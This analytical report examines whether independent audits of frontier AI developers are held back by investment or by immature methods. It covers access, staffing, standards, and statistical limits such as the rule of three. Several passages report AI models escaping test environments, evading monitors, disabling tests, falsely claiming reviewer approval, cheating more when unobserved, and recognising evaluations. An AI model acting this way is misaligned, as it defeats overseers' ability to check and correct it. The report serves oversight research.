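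A legislature can require access and publication before anyone has settled how dangerous a model may be, as Illinois has done. The first audits under the accord are due to begin about a year before the Illinois duty, so the companies and their auditors will have to agree on terms for both privately. If the companies adopted the Illinois terms now, readers of the first reports would at least know who did the work, what the auditors examined and why any passages were missing.

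## The argument that audits depend on investment, not technique

Laws and agreements can require an audit that nobody is able to carry out. Some people who work on AI evaluation think the main obstacle is how much developers are willing to spend and disclose, while others think nobody yet knows how to do the work well enough. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they use "feasible" in different senses.

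### Three senses of "feasible"

People may call an audit feasible because a method for it exists, because somebody could carry it out now with available staff and access, or because its results would be enough to support a particular conclusion. Suppose a developer has promised to test, before each release, whether the model gives help with biological weapons. An auditor has a method for checking this, which is to compare the dates in the test logs with the release dates, but can use it only if the company shares its logs. The results would then show whether the company ran the tests on time, but not whether its models are harmless.

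*FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper about reporting flaws in AI systems, says recent studies and pilots demonstrate the "feasibility and value" of independent evaluation. They show that outsiders can do such work and learn something from it, but their results do not necessarily settle whether a model is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* addresses whether results are sufficient by asking how to ensure they are useful now that companies have promised evaluators access. Brundage and colleagues describe their two highest assurance levels as not yet "technically and organizationally feasible", meaning that both the methods and the organisations to use them are missing.

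A company that doesn't want an auditor can truthfully say that no audit would prove its model safe, and use this to refuse an audit that would only establish whether it ran its tests. Evaluators, by contrast, are tempted to present a completed project as proof that auditing works.

### Who makes the argument

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, comes close to making this argument in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Chan says companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Chan considers short testing windows, limited model access and expensive benchmarks all "downstream of this problem".

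Miles Brundage, lead author of the January auditing paper, worked at OpenAI before co-founding AVERI, a think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quotes him as saying of these developers, "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts". In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls frontier auditing "hard but doable" and says the best audits will always take some money and time because they need computing power and skilled labour.

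METR's founder, Beth Barnes, thinks a rational society would put a larger share of AI investment into governance, safety evaluation and risk research, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of her interview with Business Insider.

None of the three makes the whole argument. A reconstruction from their remarks has four steps:

1. Useful methods for auditing AI developers already exist.
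2. The remaining gaps shrink as auditors get more money, staff and access.
3. The companies control the money, the staff and the access.
4. Missing audits therefore reflect what companies choose to do, not what is technically possible.

Whether existing methods are good enough is a separate question, and the rest of the argument could fail even if they are.

### What more time, access and money would buy

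Developers could fix several of the testers' complaints simply by starting tests earlier and raising usage limits. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access, limited information and short deadlines can make evaluations less rigorous.

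According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before release. It also said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious known way around them. The UK's AI Security Institute could not check the final version properly. The institute has the skill to run such a test, so a little more time and a working copy of the final system would probably have been enough.

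Money helps most where the test materials are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which a model must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal thinks doing this responsibly would mean buying details of such flaws on the exploit market, where each costs $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A benchmark with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million. It would also need new flaws regularly, because a model can look up a flaw once it becomes public.

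METR could hardly afford that. Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a page on a nonprofit-data site, lists METR's 2025 operating budget as about $8.2 million, so the benchmark would take between an eighth and a quarter of it. A large developer could pay for it easily. One frontier company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would cost less, but the model would be targeting other people's working software.

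### Why money buys people slowly

Staff are harder to get than computing power. Barnes said in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed and that its real constraint was the supply of talent. METR then had 35 staff and offered salaries of up to $503,000. At that salary, its entire 2025 budget would pay about 16 people. Barnes has also written that fundraising limits METR's recruiting "to some degree", because AI companies pay so much. Both statements can be true if more money would let METR hire a few more people who would otherwise work for AI developers, but there are too few qualified people for it to hire many more.

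The plans for embedded evaluators show how small the field is. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, about a sixth of METR's August staff. If METR sent six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, it would need 36, more than it had in August. Other evaluators can share the work, but the AI Evaluator Forum wants each company to host several organisations, which multiplies the people needed.

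Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, sets a still higher requirement. He told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because a role without a counterpart "can't be audited". This is probably too strict, since a bank's auditors bring in specialists when they need them rather than employing a counterpart for every trader. But an auditor who has never trained a large model may not notice an odd training decision, and most people with that experience work for developers.

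Brundage proposes addressing the shortage with "dream teams", which he told Kahn might combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing firm, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. This would reduce the shortage, since an experienced financial auditor can check whether a company followed its release procedure without knowing how to train a model. It would help less with the technical work, because the few people who can do it are in demand everywhere.

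AI can do some of the reading, as it did in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, but so far it has been little help in designing tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

The claim that gaps shrink with resources is therefore mostly right about time, computing power and access, but it holds for people only over a longer period. No amount of money would produce many experienced auditors by the end of December, when the six companies are due to have hired theirs. The Illinois duty begins in 2028, which leaves time to train people.

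### What the companies control

Developers control almost all access to their systems. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. GovAI notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

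Companies also influence how much legal risk researchers face when they test products uninvited. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged them. A promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith would cost a company very little, so lack of money can't explain its absence.

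Some caution about giving evaluators access is reasonable. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers, on the risks of such access and how to reduce them. But a developer that accepts precautions against these risks still decides how much to show evaluators.

The companies have much less control over money, since donors, investors and governments can also pay:

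- AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 towards a goal of $13 million, which was to cover 14 staff for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs.
- Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI measures AI progress and doesn't audit companies, but the grant is nearly three times METR's 2025 budget.
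- Mercor, a company that evaluates AI agents for businesses, raised $750 million in November, as reported by Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. This is roughly 90 times METR's 2025 budget.

Investors will evidently fund evaluation when they expect customers to buy it. A business will pay to find out whether an AI agent can do its accounts. Far fewer buyers will pay to learn whether a developer's unreleased models are under control, although the answer may matter more to the public.

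Governments could pay for that. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* mentions possible legislation that would raise the budget of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and write its role into law. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can do most of the auditing, because they struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to adapt as quickly as companies do. They still want governments to set minimum requirements and supervise the auditors.

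Developers can't stop anyone from becoming an auditor, but they influence staffing indirectly because evaluators have to match the salaries developers offer. The claim that companies control all three resources is therefore right about access, partly right about staff and mostly wrong about money.

### Whether missing audits are a choice

A large developer can easily afford the fee. An AAL-2 audit at the minimum estimate of $1 million would cost about 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million, and 0.01% for a company with revenue of $10 billion. The largest listed companies commonly pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year.

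The fee is probably the smallest burden an audit places on a developer, though. Its engineers have to spend time answering questions, secrets may leak, and an unwelcome finding may delay a launch or lead to a lawsuit. A developer that declines an audit is more likely to be avoiding these problems than saving $1 million. "Investment" is therefore a slightly misleading word for what is missing, because letting an auditor look for problems is harder for a company than paying the fee.

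Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examines whether companies publicly act on what outside evaluators find. Its four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They narrowed these to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might be a safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

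They then looked for a public response to each finding. A response counted if the company described a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly connected it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

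The share of warnings that companies ignored could be well below 86%. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Researchers also had to judge which responses were proportionate, and others might judge differently.

Even so, the study is good evidence that companies could supply much of what is missing if they chose to. Once an outsider has published its findings, a company needs no new science and little money to write two paragraphs about what it changed. The study also suggests that more spending on evaluation will not be enough, because more findings would do little good if nobody had to answer them. The researchers propose formal rules on response, repair and follow-up, like those in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries.

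Ordinary AI products complicate the argument because someone other than the developer often decides whether to invest in evaluation. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) call the evaluation of AI in use "strikingly thin", with many organisations relying on fixed benchmarks, internal demonstrations or short trials. They argue that American law on procurement and on measuring the performance of public programmes already gives government agencies the authority to demand more thorough evaluation. If so, an agency that buys an untested tool for allocating benefits shares responsibility with the supplier for the lack of testing.

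New York's bias audits are a different kind of exception. They are cheap, they use simple arithmetic, and independent auditors are available. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* suggests that the law's scope is too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. Spending more on the same calculation would not widen that scope.

### Paying for a good result

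Companies that invest more in audits will also have more influence over auditors. An evaluator that doubles its staff with a developer's money has twice as many salaries to cover if the developer leaves. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most consequential risks or the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

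*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, written by someone who works with the campaign group ControlAI, goes further. It argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies and that evaluators are not independent of them. The point about the burden of proof is a good one. If a company may release a model unless outsiders show that it is dangerous, the company benefits when they have too little time to do so. More funding for evaluators would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

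But the fault lies in how people use the results. An auditor can return the burden of proof to the company by reporting that it supplied too little evidence for its claim. The risk that companies will buy favourable results is also a reason to send the money through a third party, such as a common fund, rather than to spend less.

### Standards that no company can buy alone

A developer can pay for an audit that is excellent by its own criteria but that readers can't compare with other companies' audits. A standard is useful only if several companies and auditors adopt it. Brundage calls AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold standard" that specifies, for example, when auditors should see information about training.

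Public rules haven't filled the gap. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice (Charnock et al.). A company could therefore give minimal access and still claim to have followed the code.

The companies could settle some of this together. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body like FINRA, the industry organization that polices American brokers. In May, OpenAI had published its own recommendations, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), hoping to inform new standards.

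The lack of standards is a valid excuse for any one developer, but a weak one for the three largest, which could write standards together. Leaving this to them alone would be risky because they could choose tests they already pass. Outside evaluators and governments would need a say in what the tests measure.

### Losing ground to competitors

A developer that accepts strict audits may lose time to competitors that don't. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result for the specific model, nine of them by launch. The companies may have tested more in private, but they evidently aren't spending time on public checks.

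American companies have been moving in the wrong direction too. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier safety commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. None of the companies the institute ranked scored above a C+. Competition may explain the weakened commitments, or the companies may have found them inconvenient, but the grades don't show which.

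How much an audit harms a company's competitive position depends on whether a release has to wait for it. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so a leading company that held back each model for one could fall behind. But an audit of the company's practices can run alongside its releases, as METR's assessment of four companies did. This takes staff time but needn't delay a release unless the auditors find a serious problem.

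Audits may also bring commercial benefits. Kahn reports that Brundage thinks business customers, insurers and investors could all demand audits, and that a publicly traded developer might face lawsuits if it neglected them and its share price then fell. Newsroom America mentions that Anthropic has recently gone public, so this incentive may soon be tested for the first time.

Competition therefore excuses a company for refusing to delay its models when its competitors won't delay theirs, but it is a poor excuse for refusing an audit that runs in the background or opposing a law that also binds those competitors. The argument about choice is stronger for developers and governments together than for any single developer.

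### Sorting the gaps

In their January paper, Brundage and colleagues compared outside assessment of frontier AI, as of December 2025, with good practice in other industries. They described weaknesses in seven areas and separately noted that the two highest assurance levels were not yet possible. The table sorts these eight gaps by what each mainly needs, though the sorting is a judgement and most of the gaps need some of each.

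| Gap | Mainly needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish little about outside tests, and sometimes don't name the testers | Institutions | A common reporting rule would cost little |
| Most evaluators can only query the model | Institutions | Developers already have the access; auditors need rights to it and secure ways to use it |
| The quality of tests varies, and some don't measure what they are meant to | Science | More runs of a bad test don't make it a good one |
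| Standards are at an early stage, and contracts are confidential | Institutions | Several parties have to agree |
| Assessments are one-off snapshots | Money | Repeat tests need staff and computing power |
| Assessors study models more than companies | Money | Teams need people who can examine management and security |
| Few developers take part, and evaluators depend on their goodwill | Institutions | Only a binding duty removes the dependence |
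| The two highest assurance levels are out of reach | Science | Nobody can yet prove that a company has hidden nothing |

The main need is institutions for four of the eight gaps, money for two, and science for two. Similarly, five of the paper's eight recommended next steps are new rules or bodies: an overseer for auditors, an accreditation programme, legal protection for good-faith researchers, clear insurance rules for AI risks, and audit requirements in government purchasing. The other three are funding to check audit quality, research into better methods, and trials of the most demanding audits.

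The investment argument is therefore right that most of what is missing isn't technique, but spending more would not be enough. A developer could triple its spending on evaluators and still decide what they see, and its competitors could still decline to take part. Even a willing developer with a generous budget could not be sure of closing the two scientific gaps, because it can only fund research into them.

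## What auditors cannot yet establish at any price

The argument that missing audits reflect companies' choices assumes that good enough methods already exist, which is true for many claims about a company's conduct. Claims about a model's future behaviour are harder to check, because the auditor has to infer what the model might do later from a limited number of tests. More money and access make that inference more reliable, but only up to a point.

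### Rare failures

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 test conversations with a customer-service agent, and the agent never reveals another customer's data. The auditor still can't report a failure rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can therefore look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

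After n clean tests, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The PCAOB's example of 60 clean items and a 5% limit uses the same arithmetic.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but these tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need three million tests without a failure. At five cents a conversation, those tests would cost $150,000, which a developer can easily afford. If each test were a long agent task costing $10, they would cost $30 million, more than three times METR's 2025 budget.

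The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If the auditor's grading software spots only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Faulty tests matter more as failures get rarer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not report the difficulty at which an AI agent succeeds 99% of the time, partly because that would require many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

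An auditor learns much less from running 100 requests 30 times each than from running 3,000 different requests, because repeating a request often produces the same result. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the tests resemble real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study, used an AI model to grade real coding-agent sessions for behaviours including "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review of its work without the user's permission. Severe cases occurred in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.0% of 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff. If there were no severe cases in the staff sessions,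 the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.08% for their rate, and the public rate was more than 20 times that limit. Different models may account for some of the gap, but an auditor who had seen only Transluce's sessions would have badly underestimated the risk to other users.

Invented test questions have a similar problem. UK AISI collected 3,152 questions from about 750 people in 49 countries to test whether AI systems disclose their identity when people probe for it. The questions were far more diverse than machine-written ones, and their phrasing and context affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. Auditors can mostly solve this part of the problem by paying to collect real questions.

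Auditors don't have to sample at random. A skilled tester who searches for weaknesses may find in an afternoon a failure that would take millions of random tests to reach, and the developer can then fix it. But a search like this doesn't show how often the system fails, and if it finds nothing, the tester may have searched poorly.

### Models that notice who is asking

Even realistic questions may not produce realistic behaviour if the model reacts to who is asking. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment that kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model believed it was talking to. The experiment mainly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which can include the user's e-mail address in the text the model reads.

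The researchers prepared 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. For each identity, Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded an AI's answers, and responded to potentially harmful requests. They then compared Claude's average response to each person with its average response to ordinary Americans.

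With the well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. It gave grades 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It also more often reasoned before answering, by 4 percentage points in the dilemmas and 10 percentage points on the borderline requests.

The effects for some individuals were larger than these averages. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious, but 14 points more likely to be suspicious when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender. Askell's apparent identity lowered confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant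 in 16.

When the researchers repeated most of the experiment on GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, an invented person with a Redwood Research e-mail address produced the second-largest overall shift. Redwood is a nonprofit that has helped test OpenAI's monitoring. The same identity ranked only 37th on Claude, so an auditor can't easily predict which models will react to which identities.

The effects are too small to overturn most audit findings. Rates of outright refusal hardly changed on average, and a pilot found no effect on some clearer-cut tasks, such as judging whether a transcript showed cheating. Zhong and colleagues measured answers to fixed prompts, not how well the models performed on critical work.

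However, even a small effect undermines the assumption behind the rule of three. The rule applies only to situations like the tests, and an auditor's presence may make the tests unlike ordinary use. If a model is more careful with auditors than with customers, three million clean tests would give a very precise estimate of its failure rate with auditors, which would be lower than its failure rate with customers.

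An auditor can use an ordinary name and e-mail address, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. METR's *Notes* summarise a study from November 2026 by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, who had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

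Early evidence also suggests that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, although it had cheated very little in most of the environments designed to tempt it. An auditor who used only those environments would have overestimated its honesty.

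### Seeing through good behaviour

Reading a model's written reasoning helps less with this problem than it used to. Zhong and colleagues found that GLM-4.6 mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3%, yet their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the experiment, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

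METR's *Progress Report March - June* (2026) used information about the models' architecture to show that the most capable models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A model would therefore probably have to write down a complicated plan, where a monitor could read it. But small changes in behaviour don't need a plan. Claude was still less confident with well-known AI people when Zhong and colleagues turned its reasoning off.

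Researchers are also trying to detect evaluation awareness inside the model. Anthropic used tools that interpret a model's internal activity to review its automated behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that treating the situation as a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. Readers can't correct for a bias if they don't know its direction. Anthropic could reduce part of this uncertainty by investigating further and publishing what it finds.

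Some testers go further and adjust the model's internal activity during a test so that it is less aware of being tested. But this awareness may take more than one form. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found that the model Qwen3-32B sometimes interpreted a user as testing its ability to follow instructions and sometimes as testing its boundaries. The two interpretations predicted very different rates of compliance. A tester who suppressed both could change the result without making it more realistic.

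Another approach is to make the test harder to recognise. In *AutoHoney*, a Google DeepMind publication, researchers placed opportunities for sabotage in four real codebases. Recognising the test usually kept models from scheming, but some schemed anyway. The researchers gave the models conflicting goals through prompts and planted documents, so the results don't show how often a model would scheme without such encouragement.

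Chiodo proposes studying models in real use. He told Krywko that testing environments "cannot be trusted alone" and that auditors must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Steinhardt is not convinced by having people review random interactions, because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

Chiodo's argument is the better one when the product is ordinary and the fault fairly common. Zhang's study found agents falsely claiming approval from reviewers and quietly disabling tests, without any scenario invented to tempt them. For catastrophic failures, Steinhardt's objection is decisive, because an auditor who waits for the first case will act too late. Ordinary users also rarely give a model a chance to do anything catastrophic, so millions of harmless conversations are weak evidence of what it would do if it had one.

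An auditor could test a new model before its release by replaying recorded user conversations through it. This would catch new faults in familiar situations but be less effective at finding faults in situations that no user has yet created. The auditor would also need the developer's records and a way to protect users' privacy.

### Why a low score may mean a weak test

A high score shows that a model can do a task, provided it didn't cheat, but a low score shows only that one tester, with particular tools and a limited budget, couldn't get the model to do it. Scores depend heavily on the software around the model. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the practical improvement in AI between April and December 2025 to programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. An auditor who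 tests a model without such a program may find that it fails at something customers already use it for.

METR's process for careful elicitation usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is longer than some outside testers now get. METR first tries different programs on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then has the model attempt each task in a larger set six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all. Staff check for cheating and for attempts where the model ran out of computing budget.

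Even harder tests can't reliably measure a model's abilities when it passes nearly all of them. METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would need. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

The analyst's choices also matter more near this ceiling. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier models. The human completion times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a plausible systematic error in them would move time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's measured horizon were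 ten hours, its true horizon could be anywhere from about four to 23 hours, so an auditor couldn't confidently say whether it was below a 16-hour threshold.

The trend is more reliable than any single measurement, since ErnestScribbler's estimates of how quickly time horizons double changed by less than 10%. But the same proportional increase in time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

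In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues found that research-related abilities were getting harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Newsroom America explains that training has improved models most where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The choice of a research direction is much harder to score, and the result may take months to arrive. An auditor can pay experts to grade such work, but they may disagree.

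A score can also make a model look more useful than it is. METR found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Auditors therefore have to consider that a score may overstate or understate what a model can do.

Auditors can pay for harder tests, but the price keeps rising. *We're actually running out of benchmarks*, a LessWrong post, reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000. If a new benchmark had 100 tasks that each took an expert a month of 160 hours, paying two experts $100 an hour to attempt each task would cost $3.2 million before anyone tested a model. METR's original data showed time horizons doubling every four months. If that pace continued, models' time horizons would quadruple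 during the eight months it might take to build a benchmark.

Full access doesn't remove the uncertainty either. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic in October had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. Anthropic's own staff had the evidence and good reason to want the answer, so their uncertainty suggests that better access and bigger budgets would not settle every question about frontier AI.

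Auditors can still reach useful conclusions if they state how much effort they put into testing. For example, they might report that three experts with two weeks and $50,000 of computing power could not get a model above half the danger threshold. That result is reassuring while the margin is wide, but much less so as models approach the threshold, when people most need to know whether a model can cross it.

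### What the company has not shown

An auditor can find out whether a company's list of models is accurate by checking every item on it, but has to start from evidence outside the list to find out whether it is complete. Financial auditors do this by asking banks and suppliers about a company's debts. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is probably computing power, since training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks.

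A company could hide a substantial training run in what looks like ordinary downtime. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours over 90 days, and its records account for 93% of those hours. The missing 7% is about 15 million chip-hours, enough to run 20,000 chips for a month. The auditor would also have to distinguish training from serving customers, and find any chips the company rented elsewhere.

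Small changes are even easier to hide. Further training on 100 chips for a day uses 2,400 chip-hours, about 0.001% of the total, but might remove a model's refusals or add a hidden trigger. Auditors would probably miss such a run even with excellent accounting of computing power.

In one proposal for verifying more of this, a company saves copies of a model throughout training and lets an auditor rerun randomly chosen sections to check whether the recorded data produces the next copy. By the rule of three, an auditor who reran 300 sections without a mismatch could be 95% confident that the company had falsified fewer than 1% of all sections. Small numerical differences between runs complicate the comparison, and the method cannot detect a run the company never disclosed. The stricter checks that Brundage and colleagues propose for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to address this, but nobody has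 yet shown that they work across a whole frontier developer.

Missing incidents are a harder problem, because the company may not know about them. METR's assessment of four companies relied partly on incidents the companies reported privately, and on their statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Jurkovic and colleagues had less evidence for their October review, which they based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. They could judge the report's reasoning but had little chance of noticing what it left out.

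If the company keeps good logs, auditors can use statistics to estimate how many incidents they have missed. Suppose one team searches the logs and finds 40 incidents, while a second team finds 30, of which 20 are on the first team's list. The second team has found half of the first team's incidents, so its 30 are probably about half of a total of 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten remain unfound. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both teams to spot, and neither team can find an incident that left no trace in the logs.

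### Which claims an auditor can check

The table sorts claims by what an auditor could establish in late 2026. "More access or money" means a method exists but the auditor may lack the records, time or budget to use it. The limits on failure rates apply only to situations like those in the tests.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This tool's selection rates differ by group | Checkable now | The auditor needs only the selection records and simple arithmetic |
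| This public model can find a serious software flaw | Checkable now | One genuine success is enough |
| This chatbot fails in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations | Checkable now | 3,000 varied, clean tests support it |
| This chatbot fails in fewer than one in a million conversations | More access or money | The auditor needs three million clean tests and very reliable grading |
| The company ran every safety test it promised | More access or money | The answer is in the company's test logs and release records |
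| The company's public statement matches its private estimates | More access or money | METR checked this once Anthropic shared its private report |
| AI agents inside the company could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation | More access or money | METR reached this judgement about four companies with access to internal models, but it can quickly go out of date |
| Nobody could get dangerous biological help from this model | Beyond present methods | A failed attempt may reflect weak elicitation |
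| The company has disclosed every model, training run and incident | Beyond present methods | No tested method can rule out small runs or unrecorded incidents |
| This model behaves the same whether or not it detects a test | Beyond present methods | Tests can reveal a difference but can't rule one out |
| This model will not act against its developers | Beyond present methods | The auditor would have to predict its behaviour in situations that no test has reproduced |
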